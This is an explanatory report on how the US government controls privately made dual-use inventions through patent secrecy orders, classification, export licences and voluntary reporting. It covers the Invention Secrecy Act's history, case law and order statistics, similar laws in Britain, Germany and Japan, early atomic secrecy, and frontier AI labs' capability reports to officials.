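# State secrecy orders and control over privately disclosed dual-use inventions

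## What state control of a private invention means

A government can take control of an invention that it neither made nor paid for. US officials have done so by forbidding inventors to describe their work, requiring a licence before anything crosses the border, and sometimes just asking inventors to keep quiet. Nearly all these inventions are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military or intelligence uses. Explosives are the old example. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, quotes a British brigadier general who asked, after the Treaty of Versailles, how anyone was to tell war explosives from commercial ones when army engineers and quarrymen both use dynamite. Ciphers and, more recently, advanced AI models raise the same difficulty.

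Someone who privately makes a dual-use invention can publish it, keep it secret, or tell the government. Publication brings credit but cannot be undone. Keeping the invention as a trade secret preserves a commercial lead until somebody leaks it or works it out independently, which trade-secret law allows. Some inventors tell the government because they want a patent, a contract, or permission to export, and others because they have found something dangerous and think officials ought to know. An inventor can also combine these options, and the order matters. US patent law allows an inventor to publish first and still file an application within a limited period. Nestor argues that this has made secrecy orders less effective, because the details may be public before officials see the application.

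### The patent bargain

A patent gives its holder the right to exclude others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited term. In exchange, the government requires that whatever is new in the invention enter the public domain, according to *Patent Security Reviews* by DTSA, the Pentagon office that coordinates military review of patent applications. The applicant has to describe the invention fully and exactly enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use it. The law firm Winston & Strawn, in its account of a 2023 Supreme Court decision on that duty, highlights Justice Neil Gorsuch's description of the arrangement as a "bargain". In 1974, the Court described exclusive use as "the high price" that the government willingly pays for disclosure, in a passage quoted in Pershern's *Taking Inventors' Lunch Money* (2007).

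The patent bargain assumes that the country gains when people read the description of an invention. For a new explosive or a new cipher, that may be false, because a description exact enough to earn a patent would also give foreign armies working instructions. Officials therefore review applications before publication. Locke, in *The Invention Secrecy Act*, describes the Patent Office as a "funnel" through which the government can learn of hundreds of thousands of inventions a year before the public does. If a defence agency objects to one of them, the inventor, who has already given the government full instructions, receives no patent while the objection stands and cannot choose to publish instead. The inventor can only claim compensation under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the statute behind the present system.

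### The forms of control

With a secrecy order, the US Commissioner of Patents directs an applicant to keep an invention secret and withholds the patent. According to *Secrecy Orders*, a chapter of the USPTO's manual, the Commissioner issues the order once the head of a defence agency gives notice that disclosure would harm national security, without separately assessing the danger. The order covers the invention in any form, so the inventor may not disclose it in a talk or paper, or to employees who did not already know about it. It lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed repeatedly.

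Classification is the government's formal marking of information as secret, which limits who may see it. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) ranked it as the most stringent of these controls because it governs all access, while export rules govern only what foreigners may learn. But classification normally covers only the government's own information. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official may classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it. Cryptology and scientific matters relating to national security are eligible subjects, but the subject alone is not enough. A discovery that a company makes with its own money and staff does not, on its face, meet the ownership or control condition. Nuclear information is the main exception. US law calls it Restricted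 Data and treats it as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it.

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item, software or technical knowledge to a foreign country or person. The Commerce Department licenses dual-use items and the State Department licenses munitions. Showing a foreign engineer round a laboratory in Ohio, or answering the engineer's questions there, can also count as an export, known as a deemed export. Most licence requirements come from published rules, but the Commerce Department can also impose one privately by notifying a single company, in an is-informed letter, that it now needs a licence for a stated export. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has sent such letters fairly regularly over semiconductor sales to China, and the government does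 not make them public.

The milder forms of control work through agreement. Under prepublication review, authors show papers to a government agency before publishing them. An agency that funds research can write this requirement or other limits into the grant or contract, which the researcher can refuse only by giving up the money. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reproduces the terms of a National Science Foundation grant from December 1980. The grant holder had to offer the foundation any results that might need classifying and delay publication for up to sixty days while officials decided whether to classify them.

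Officials can also ask an inventor to stay silent, though the request has no legal force. The National Academies panel observed that the government has often got what it wanted by persuasion. These requests are the hardest form of control to study because an inventor who complies leaves little evidence, and outsiders can seldom tell whether the inventor stayed silent because of a request or out of caution.

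Except for nuclear secrecy, these controls don't give the state a general power to silence a private person who has discovered something. US courts regard a restriction imposed before anyone has spoken as the least tolerable kind under the First Amendment, and the National Academies panel doubted that national security would justify one in most circumstances. This is probably part of the reason compulsory controls depend on a particular act or tie, such as an application, an export or a grant. The trigger is the act that gives the state its legal power, which need not be the act by which the state learns of the invention.

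### How the state finds out

Sometimes the law requires a filing. Seeking a patent is voluntary, but applicants must describe the invention in full, and the application is then screened for security whether or not they think of it. Many applicants probably don't know that they are telling a defence agency anything. The current list of sensitive subjects is secret, and Nestor stresses how little warning a private inventor gets.

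An inventor may instead ask for a ruling. An exporter who is unsure whether a product counts as a munition can send the State Department a commodity jurisdiction request, and the ruling determines which licensing rules apply. In June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told officials to design a similar voluntary scheme for AI developers, in which they can ask whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model", a label for models with advanced cyber capabilities.

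In a voluntary confidential report, the maker of an invention tells officials about it without being legally required to and without seeking a ruling or a right in return. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had promptly told the US government, and had consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They are withholding their methods, and it is unclear from their statement how far the government prompted that decision.

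Officials may also learn of an invention at its public release, when they read the paper, buy the product or try the model along with everybody else. Control at that stage comes too late to keep the invention secret, but it can still stop sales or cut off users. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models that customers were already using.

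### What each route can prove

When a patent application leads to a secrecy order, the application both informs the agency of the invention and provides the trigger for the order. If the inventor had instead described the same device in a private letter to the Pentagon, officials would have known just as much, but the Commissioner would have had no application to seal. Patent cases alone, however many there are, therefore cannot show that the state's knowledge of an invention causes it to take control.

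Nor does filing lead to control very often. Nestor, working from figures that the Federation of American Scientists collected, puts the average at 15 new secrecy orders a year on private inventors over a recent five-year period. Set against Locke's hundreds of thousands of inventions, that is fewer than one in ten thousand. (Most of those inventions are of no interest to any army, of course. The rate for new ciphers must be far higher, and it is the rate one would actually want.)

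People tend to request rulings on items they already suspect fall under the rules, so even many answers confirming control would be weak evidence that asking causes it. Often the answer only confirms a restriction that already applied.

A voluntary confidential report comes closest to a fair test of whether knowing about an invention leads officials to control it, because the report informs them, usually without a separate trigger for control. If they impose control soon afterwards and nothing else has happened, the report is the likely cause. Usually, though, the company has since released a product, a rival has made the same discovery, or officials had been worried about the technology for months and would have acted anyway. Interpreting a case therefore depends heavily on its dates and on the legal power officials used.

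The public record also probably overrepresents the controls that people fought, and it may completely omit reports that led to quiet, effective control. Is-informed letters and quiet requests can stay hidden for decades, while an inventor who protests to the newspapers becomes a famous case.

### Ciphers and keys

Much of the American record concerns cryptography, so a few terms need defining. A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In a modern cipher, the key is a string of binary digits. The procedure can be public as long as the key stays secret.

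An attacker can always try every key in turn. How long that takes depends on the key's length in binary digits, or bits. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each added bit doubles the work. A machine that tries a billion keys a second gets through every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes, but it needs a little over two years for 56-bit keys and about 10^22 years for 128-bit keys. This is why governments that wanted to keep reading other people's messages have cared so much about small differences in key length.

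However, key length sets only an upper limit on a cipher's security. An attacker with a mathematical shortcut can break a cipher without trying every key, so even a long key may offer no protection. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported were in the underlying mathematics and, as the companies pointed out, had always been there.

The National Security Agency (NSA) both breaks foreign governments' ciphers and protects American ones. Wallerstein describes official worries that open research in cryptography might give foreign governments ciphers the NSA would struggle to break, alert them to flaws in the ones they already use, or endanger American codes. But suppressing a good cipher also keeps it from American businesses such as banks. Wallerstein records the concern that businesses need strong ciphers against fraud and sabotage, so too much secrecy could itself damage national security.

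### Frontier AI labs and capability reports

A frontier AI lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. A capability report is a non-public report in which a lab tells a government what its models can do, including unreleased models.

Labs also give the government information without writing a document, by letting officials test their models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the Commerce Department. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators from across the government may take part. The Commerce Department also licenses dual-use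 exports, so a lab has some reason to wonder where its information will go.

A capability report discloses different information from a patent application. A patent applicant must explain how the invention works, while a lab can report that a model is good at finding flaws in ciphers without revealing how it built the model. But a tester with access to the model can use that ability immediately, whereas a reader of a patent must first build the invention. When researchers at the two labs reported the findings of December 2026, they told officials about both a discovery and a capability, because they had come upon particular weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

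A lab deciding whether to make such a report will want to know whether telling the state in confidence leads to control, or whether something else does, such as a patent filing, government money or the release itself. Officials cannot act on a model they have never heard of, but silence only protects a commercial model until the lab releases it. The lab may then face the same restriction when customers already depend on the product.

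## Secrecy orders on patents, from 1917 to today

Congress first gave officials power over private patent applications in October 1917, six months after the United States entered the First World War. If granting a patent might harm public safety or defence, or help the enemy, the Commissioner of Patents could order the inventor to keep the invention secret and could withhold the patent until the war ended. The inventor could claim payment only after offering the invention to the government for its use. The power lapsed when the war ended.

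Congress restored the power in peacetime, on 1 July 1940. It intended the new orders to last two years, but extended them after the United States entered the war. The Army and Navy set up a joint board to advise the Patent Office on which applications to keep secret, and by the end of the war the office had issued more than 11,000 orders. It lifted over 6,500 of them in a mass release that began in 1945, but several hundred stayed in force. Officials added more as the Cold War began, and by 1951 almost 2,400 applications were secret.

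These orders remained in force only because the war had not legally ended. No peace treaty with Japan had yet taken effect, and Nestor points out that the treaty would automatically have opened the applications still under orders, so the drafters of the Invention Secrecy Act had a deadline. They also argued that people make and develop the inventions useful in war "during times of peace", so a power limited to wartime would miss many of them. The drafters wanted inventors to keep bringing military ideas to the government, so the Act let inventors claim compensation for the harm an order did them without first having to offer the invention for official use.

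President Truman signed the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 in February 1952, and Congress re-enacted it that July as sections 181 to 188 of Title 35, part of a new patent code. The peacetime rules hardly operated for most of the Act's first three decades, because Truman had declared a national emergency in December 1950, during the Korean War, and under the Act an order made during an emergency lasts as long as the emergency does. For the Act's purposes, that emergency lasted until 1979. When a House subcommittee held hearings in 1980, critics complained that Congress had never properly justified peacetime secrecy. This seems a little harsh, since the drafters did explain why the government might need to hide an invention in peacetime. They said much less about how long a private person should have to stay silent, or who should check the agency's judgment.

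### From application to order

Nothing in the Act begins until somebody files for a patent, so the Commissioner has no power over a lecture or a product. In 1979, after secrecy orders on cryptographers had caused a public row, the director of the NSA conceded that nobody would have considered an order if the inventor had taken the work to a scholarly journal instead, a remark that Nestor takes from the House committee's 1980 report. (Restricted Data is the exception, since it needs no filing.)

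The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* sets out two procedures. One applies when the government has a property interest in the invention, usually because it employed the inventor or paid for the work. The head of the interested agency need only believe that publication "might" harm national security, and the Commissioner must then issue a secrecy order.

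A secrecy order on a private invention requires two judgments. The Commissioner first decides whether publication might be harmful and, if so, opens the application to the defence agencies. The Act names the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, whose role has since passed to the Energy Department. The president can add others, as George W. Bush did with Homeland Security in 2003. Everyone who inspects the file signs a dated acknowledgement. An agency must then conclude that disclosure "would" be detrimental, which is a higher bar than "might", at least on paper. If it does, the Commissioner must issue the order. The law does not require a judge to approve the order or an outside expert to review the agency's opinion.

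The Commissioner's share of this work is small. Two unions of federal employees described it to a federal court in October 2025, while fighting a presidential order that had stripped them of bargaining rights on national security grounds. According to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), they said that just 25 of almost 9,000 examiners do the screening, as a side duty, and spend little more than two minutes on each application. The unions wanted the work to look minor, but two minutes on each of 600,000 applications comes to 20,000 hours a year, or about 20 working weeks for each of the 25. Two minutes is hardly long enough to weigh the military importance of a new alloy, so the screeners are probably just matching applications against a list.

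Officials call this secret list the Patent Security Category Review List. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group, obtained the 1971 edition under the Freedom of Information Act. Nestor's examples from it include chemical warfare agents, inflatable boats, solar photovoltaic generators and noise devices for psychological warfare. One entry covers any weapons system whose components produce a "unique result or results", which would seem to include most new weapons. The government also released the 2009 edition, but blacked out nearly everything except the names of the broad groups, which match those of 1971. In a 1997 law article on private inventors and the Invention Secrecy Act, Sabing Lee reported that the listed fields covered about 3 per cent of all applications, and that between 5 and 10 per cent of the applications the military reviewed ended up under an order, so very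 few applications overall received one.

Even a plainly dangerous invention doesn't always get a secrecy order. An inventor named Farag applied for a patent on a cheap, fast way to separate uranium-235, which he said was suitable for making nuclear bombs, and asked the government to make it secret. The Defense and Energy departments had the legal power to do so but declined, perhaps because they thought the process wouldn't work or wasn't new. Farag sued to force them, later adding a claim for $500 million. In 2007 a federal court in Illinois held that the danger from somebody reading the application was too remote to give him standing.

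### The three types of order

The USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026) describes three types of order. Type 1, the mildest, is meant to let the owner use the technical data as widely as possible while preventing any disclosure that would amount to an unlawful export, and it comes with a permit to file in certain friendly countries. Type 2 covers applications that contain classified information, which must be handled like any other classified material. Type 3 is the general order, which the office uses where neither of the others fits, including when an agency outside the Defense Department has asked for it. For a private inventor with no security clearance and no classified material, a Type 3 order can close a domestic business that a Type 1 order might leave largely intact.

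The examiner usually works on a secret application until the office would normally grant the patent, then stops. If the examiner rejects it, the applicant must appeal or lose the application, but the office ordinarily won't hear the appeal until the secrecy order is lifted. If an agency shows that examination itself would be risky, the Commissioner seals the file.

### Renewal, appeal and punishment

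The statute does not limit how many times a secrecy order can be renewed. The Commissioner must renew it each year if the agency affirms that the national interest still requires secrecy. William Friedman, the US Army's leading codebreaker, applied for a patent on a cipher machine in 1936, but the patent was not issued until 2000, by which time the machine was obsolete.

In a declared war, secrecy orders last until a year after the fighting stops, and in a declared national emergency, until six months after the emergency ends. The United States has been under at least one declared emergency continuously since November 1979, so on a literal reading no order since then has needed renewal. The USPTO still renews them every year, probably because the National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires a president who declares an emergency to specify which emergency powers officials may use.

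Applicants can petition to have the order removed, to change its terms, or to get permission to tell particular people. The USPTO forwards each petition to the appropriate defense agency to decide, usually the one that wanted the order. If the petition fails, the owner can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor thinks success is unlikely, since an applicant may never learn why the agency objected and so has little to argue against. The USPTO expects about five petitions a year for removal and about twenty for disclosure or modification, out of more than 6,000 orders.

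Someone who breaks an order can lose the patent, because the Commissioner may treat the invention as abandoned from the moment of the disclosure. Abandonment also forfeits every claim against the government based on the invention, including for compensation. Under section 186, a deliberate breach is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison.

Sections 184 and 185 stop inventors from avoiding the secrecy system by filing abroad. Anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a licence to file for a patent in another country, unless they filed at home at least six months earlier and no secrecy order was imposed. An inventor who files abroad without the required licence can lose the American patent. An application to the USPTO counts as a request for a licence, and the office expects nearly 7,000 further petitions a year from people who want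 to file abroad quickly and have no American application. The licence requirement lets the government see considerably more inventions, because even an inventor who doesn't want an American patent must show officials the invention before seeking a foreign one. It doesn't apply to inventors who file nowhere. Section 187 exempts officials acting within their authority, and section 188 lets agencies write rules and delegate their powers.

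### Compensation

Under section 183, the owner of a patent application placed under a secrecy order can claim compensation for damage caused by the order and for any use the government made of the invention after learning of it from the application. The right begins when the USPTO notifies the applicant that, apart from the order, the application is ready for a patent. It ends six years after the patent issues. If the Commissioner has sealed the application without examination, the applicant seems unlikely ever to receive the USPTO's notice.

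The owner applies first to the agency that asked for the order. The agency can settle the whole claim by agreement. If the two sides can't agree, it may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the owner can sue for the rest. If an agency values the loss at $100,000 and the inventor values it at $400,000, the agency can pay $75,000 at once, and the inventor can sue for the difference between that and whatever the court considers just. The 75 per cent limit applies only to the agency's first payment. But for an inventor who can't afford years of litigation, the effect is much the same as what critics sometimes call an automatic loss of a quarter of the invention's value. An owner who never applied to the agency can wait for the patent and then sue directly in the Court of Federal Claims.

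Inventors did well on procedure in the early cases. In *Robinson v. United States* (1956), the court held that an inventor could still sue after an agency refused outright to pay. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), physicist Otto Halpern had devised a way to hide objects from radar, and the government argued that no court could hear a claim about the invention while it remained secret. The federal appeals court in New York disagreed. It reasoned that Congress had plainly given inventors a right to sue before the secrecy order ended, so some kind of trial had to be possible, and a judge could hold it in private if this posed no serious risk to military secrets.

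Inventors found it harder to prove a loss than to get into court. James Constant sought compensation for an order on his own application, and in decisions from 1980 to 1983 the courts required evidence of actual damage and rejected his claims as speculative. That standard is difficult to meet because the best evidence of an invention's value would be offers from buyers, and an inventor who obeys the order cannot solicit any. Hansen (2026), in *Your patent sucks*, a patent attorney's video talk, makes a similar point about inventions that might have succeeded but never reached the market. Virgil Hornback, whose application was under an order for more than a decade, sued the government repeatedly and lost.

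*Crater v. Lucent* involved the state secrets privilege rather than a secrecy order, though it is often mentioned alongside these cases. Crater's owners held a public patent on a connector for joining optical fibres under water, and accused Lucent of using their technology in work for the government. Officials invoked the privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security, and in 2005 the federal appeals court for patent cases upheld its use. An inventor can therefore obtain a patent without being subject to a secrecy order and still be unable to prove a case because the evidence concerns secret government work.

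Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who had invented a defence for aircraft against heat-seeking missiles, sued the Air Force in 2014 for compensation and claimed that the secrecy order had violated their freedom of speech. The government had lifted the order by then, so the court refused to consider the speech claim, reasoning that a past restriction caused them no continuing injury. They settled for $63,000 in December 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, an index of documents on the subject. Nestor describes theirs as essentially the only case in which anyone has properly put the First Amendment argument to a court. An inventor who wants a ruling has to sue while the order is in force, when the secrecy of the invention itself hinders the lawsuit.

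The House committee concluded in 1980 that an inventor's right to compensation was "more illusory than real". Judging by the few decisions since then, that still seems about right. There may also have been private settlements that treated inventors better, but a satisfied inventor would have had no reason to publicise one.

### How many orders there are

At the end of fiscal year 2024, in September, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force. USPTO figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show that the total has risen every year since 2020. Orders on private inventions in which the government has no property interest are called John Doe orders.

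| Fiscal year | In force at year end | New orders | Orders lifted | New John Doe orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |
| 2025 | 6,543 | 102 | 30 | 18 |

The last row rests on weaker sources. Hansen gives the total of 6,543 and the 18 John Doe orders. The counts of new and lifted orders come from an unsigned web article, bikepaths.vercel.app's *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), which is dated earlier than the figures it contains. But these counts are consistent with Hansen's total, since the 2024 total plus 102 new orders minus 30 lifted orders equals 6,543.

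The sudden rise in 2024 came from the armed forces, not from orders on private inventors. New Navy orders rose from 55 to 168 in a year, Air Force orders from 43 to 113, and orders on classified applications from 8 to 94. The figures come with no explanation. John Doe orders, which cover private inventors' applications, have become less common. By the Federation of American Scientists' count, they made up 39 of 132 new orders in fiscal 2017. In 2018 they made up 43 of 85, and the Federation called them constitutionally suspect because they restrain private speech in advance. From 2020 to 2024 they made up 76 of 674, or about one in nine.

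The NSA, the agency with the strongest interest in ciphers, asked for only two new orders in those five years, both in 2024. Few people may now try to patent anything that worries the agency, or cryptographers may simply publish their work, as the NSA's director suggested they could.

Secrecy orders also tend to last. In 2024 the agencies released about one in every 150 of the orders in force at the start of the year, which was the highest share of the five years, and in 2021 they released none.

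The rate of secrecy orders per application depends on whether one counts all new orders or only John Doe orders. USPTO director Squires (2026) told Congress that the office received about 475,233 new applications in fiscal 2025, up 2 per cent on the year before. The 102 new orders in 2025 therefore amount to one for every 4,700 applications, or about 0.02 per cent, compared with roughly one in 1,300 in 2024, when there were 356 orders. John Doe orders alone came to one in 26,000 in 2025. Nestor's figure of less than 0.003 per cent of applications is lower than the overall rates because it includes only John Doe orders.

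In their 2025 motion, the unions told the court that only about 50 of the 600,000 applications received each year end up under a secrecy order. The 600,000 figure is probably not a serious problem. The Patent Office Professional Association (2025), the examiners' union, had used it in its original complaint, and that figure may include requests to reopen an examination, which Squires's count of new filings leaves out. The figure of 50 is a bigger problem because the USPTO imposed more than twice as many orders in each of the three most recent years. The unions may have used an old number, since there were 45 orders in 2020 and 61 in 2021. They may also have counted only orders that began with the examiners' own screening and left out those that agencies requested for government inventions. Only the arithmetic supports either explanation, so the discrepancy remains unexplained.

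No court has properly tested the unions' figure either. Judge Paul Friedman heard argument on 10 December 2025 but suspended the case on 22 December to wait for appeal rulings in related disputes, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *National Weather Service Employees Organization v. Trump*. The Freedom of Information figures are a much better source for the number of orders.

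### What the orders protect and what they cost

The best defence of the programme begins with those numbers. Nearly all the orders fall on inventions that the government paid for or that its own staff made, and a contractor who has signed up to build a missile guidance system can't be very surprised to hear that it is secret. Many of the rest of the world's armies would like the designs. In August 2025, the White House (2025) called the screening essential to protecting inventions with military or other national security uses. Type 1 orders, which made up about 40 per cent of the new ones in 2024, mainly prevent exports. Against several hundred thousand applications a year, a handful of John Doe orders looks like a small price, and so few owners petition for release that most may not mind. (That last point is weaker than it sounds. A petition that goes back to the agency that asked for the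 order isn't a very attractive prospect, so silence may only mean that owners have given up.)

The best evidence on whether secrecy worked comes from the Second World War. The economist Daniel Gross studied the wartime programme in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019). Officials had concentrated secrecy orders in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. Gross could therefore compare patents whose applications had been secret for a few years with ordinary patents from the same period and field. He also tracked whether companies kept inventing in the areas where they had received orders.

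He found that the orders seemed to keep sensitive technology out of public view. They also held back later inventions that built on the hidden ones, made it harder to turn the inventions into products, and led companies to shift their patenting away from the affected fields. This last effect is the most worrying for a government that wants private firms to work on military problems. If a company gives up on radar, the government loses the radar inventions that company would have made, which is a greater loss than a three-year delay to one patent.

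This may not apply to the present, because the wartime orders were numerous and mostly short, and they fell on industries that the war had already disrupted. Demand for many military products collapsed in 1945, which would have pushed companies into other fields even without secrecy. Comparing affected with unaffected companies and fields reduces this problem but can't eliminate it, because officials chose the inventions they thought most important to the war.

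In *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?* (2023), Gaétan de Rassenfosse, Gabriele Pellegrino and Emilio Raiteri used the permanent system to study whether anyone learns from patents. Many economists doubt it, since engineers often say they don't read patents. Secrecy orders offer a test because they remove an invention's description from circulation without changing the invention. The three economists matched formerly secret patents with similar patents that had never been secret. To find follow-on inventions, they counted later patents that cited each patent and used the wording of later patents to identify inventions that resembled it.

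Secret inventions had far fewer successors by both measures. The shortfall continued after the government lifted the orders, so it wasn't simply a delay. The economists interpret this to mean that a generation of follow-on inventions was never made, because the field had lost interest in building on the secret ones by the time their descriptions were published.

A patent on a torpedo fuse, for example, might attract few successors in the open literature even without a secrecy order. Matching patents on subject and wording helps, but two patents with similar wording can differ greatly in military value, which is what the agencies were looking for. The study also depends on orders that the government eventually lifted, and nobody outside the government can measure the effect of the more than 6,000 still in force.

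An economist interested in growth would count the reduction in follow-on inventions as a harm of the secrecy order, but the agency that asked for the order would count it as a large part of the benefit, since a reader in Moscow would have learned from the description too. Neither study can separate the foreign weapons that secrecy prevented from the domestic products it prevented. The claim that secrecy orders do little harm may well be right for the programme as a whole, because there are so few orders on private inventions, but for each invention that receives one the loss appears to be large and lasting.

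The government has at times considered expanding secrecy orders. In April 2012, the USPTO asked the public whether it should also withhold patents whose publication could damage the country's economic security, in a request listed by the Federation of American Scientists. The government did not adopt this policy, which would have covered a much larger share of private inventions, including many with no military use.

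### Britain, Germany and Japan

Other countries have similar laws, and some treat the inventor a little better. In Britain, section 22 of the Patents Act 1977 lets the head of the patent office forbid publication of an application that could harm national security or public safety. The government must review the decision within nine months of filing and at least once a year after that, and it may pay compensation for hardship. Britain has also released its list of sensitive subjects with few deletions, which leads Nestor to doubt that the American list needs to be so secret. In Germany, the patent office, after consulting the Defence Ministry, must keep an invention unpublished if it is a state secret, but an applicant who hears nothing for four months may assume that no secrecy applies. Japan abolished secret patents after the Second World War and had no such system until May 2024, when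 the relevant part of its Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 took effect. The Japanese patent office screens applications in listed technical fields and passes some to the Cabinet Office for a security review. In several fields with large civilian markets, the law covers an invention only if it has a further link to the state, such as defence work or public funding. Unlike the American government, the Japanese government must notify the applicant before imposing secrecy, and the applicant can then avoid the order by withdrawing the application.

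Agreements on secret patents connect these systems. The United States signed one with Britain in 1953 and one with Japan in 1956, among others, and NATO members added a common agreement in 1960. Under these agreements, an inventor can file a secret application in an allied country, whose government keeps it secret too. Applications also come into the United States, where nine of the new orders in 2024 protected inventions of foreign origin.

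## Private atomic research under state secrecy, 1934 to 2001

In June 1934 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, applied for a British patent on a nuclear chain reaction, a process in which each reaction releases particles that cause the next. Szilard wanted the state to keep his work secret, unlike most inventors under secrecy orders, and offered it to the British government for free. The War Office turned him down on 8 October 1935, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, and the Admiralty accepted it in February 1936. The Patent Office approved the patent that March but, at Szilard's request, did not publish it until 1949.

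The Archive calls Szilard the legally recognised inventor of the atomic bomb, which makes the War Office look foolish. Alex Wellerstein, the main historian of American nuclear secrecy, judges the office less harshly in a close reading of the patent on the blog Nuclear Secrecy. Nobody had yet discovered fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus. In Szilard's main example, carbon absorbs a particle made of two neutrons and emits a single neutron, which beryllium absorbs, emitting another two-neutron particle. This chain would not grow, and nobody had shown that the two-neutron particle existed. Szilard also described a reaction that would multiply, but he knew of no element that could sustain it, and he cut from the final text a passage suggesting uranium and thorium. Wellerstein concludes that the patent described neither a bomb nor really a reactor, and that an official could reasonably have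 ignored it. If so, an inventor can disclose everything and ask for control, and an agency may still refuse because it cannot judge the invention's worth.

Szilard nearly gave up too. A note to his *Reminiscences* records that he wrote to the Admiralty withdrawing the patent on 21 December 1938, the month chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. He cancelled the withdrawal by telegram five weeks later.

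The American government took much more interest, and during the war it secretly tried to acquire all patent rights in nuclear weapons and nuclear energy. Wellerstein's *Patenting the bomb* describes this as an improvised attempt at legal control. Szilard wanted payment for his earlier patent filing, and the dispute became famous (WVIA, 2008). As late as August 1956, the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) told him that the Patent Office had found his American application on chain reactions allowable, but that the patent would issue only once the government declassified the application.

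### The physicists stop publishing

Szilard began asking colleagues to withhold their fission results in February 1939. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, most British and American physicists were willing, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French research, refused, apparently because one letter on the subject had already been published.

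The government did not want to censor atomic research itself. At a meeting of its uranium committee on 27 April 1940, an admiral told the scientists to impose whatever censorship they thought necessary, because officials would do nothing. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes the system that the physicist Gregory Breit set up that June. A committee of scientists read papers on fission before publication and circulated the sensitive ones to a few researchers. Journals would eventually print the withheld papers with their original dates, so that nobody lost credit.

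This voluntary system probably did some good. One withheld paper reported that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which makes graphite good for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain enough of.

But other physicists could notice that papers had stopped appearing. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, was up for a Stalin Prize for work on fission when a referee objected that foreign scientists had shown no interest in it. Early in 1942 Flerov checked the American and British journals and found nothing on fission, and nothing by the leading physicists in the field. He concluded that the Americans had made the research secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb without delay. That October Igor Kurchatov agreed to lead a Soviet project. *The Government's Classification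 of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, takes this account from the historian David Holloway. Soviet spies were also sending reports on Western work, so it is hard to say how much Flerov's letter mattered. But anyone who tells a government about a discovery and then abruptly stops publishing on the subject risks alerting others in the same way.

### Secret from birth

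After the war Congress made secrecy about atomic research compulsory. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only technical information. While his committee was at work, news broke of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada, and the committee gave up trying to separate basic science from technical information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead created the category of Restricted Data.

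As reworded in 1954, the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that officials have declassified. Lawyers call such information "born classified" because it is secret from the start, though the Act doesn't use the phrase. The 1954 law let companies see some of the government's data. It also let officials declassify information if its release posed no "undue risk", whereas previously they had to find that release would not harm security at all.

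The patent rules are in section 2181 of the U.S. Code's *Title 42*. Nobody can patent an invention that is useful solely in an atomic weapon. An invention with other uses can earn a patent, but the patent gives its owner no rights over use in weapons. Anyone who makes an invention or discovery useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy must also send the government a complete description of it, within 180 days of having reason to believe it is useful. The inventor can avoid the report by filing a patent application in that time, but then the Patent Office must alert the nuclear agency and show it the application. (That agency was the Atomic Energy Commission until 1975 and has been the Energy Department since 1977.)

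The House committee doubted that this gave inventors a real choice, since officials see the invention either way. In 1980 the Energy Department was sponsoring 76 secrecy orders on privately owned patent applications. Its staff recalled only one order in fourteen years on a private invention that contained no Restricted Data, so the orders mostly held up patents on information that was already secret.

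This is the clearest American case of a legal duty to disclose combined with automatic control, but the control applies whether or not the inventor discloses. An inventor who illegally fails to report still holds Restricted Data, and can go to prison for passing it on with reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help another country. Without a report, however, officials have few means of finding the information and enforcing the law. Energy Department witnesses told the committee that merely possessing Restricted Data is not an offence, and the committee concluded that officials could not make private citizens submit their work for clearance.

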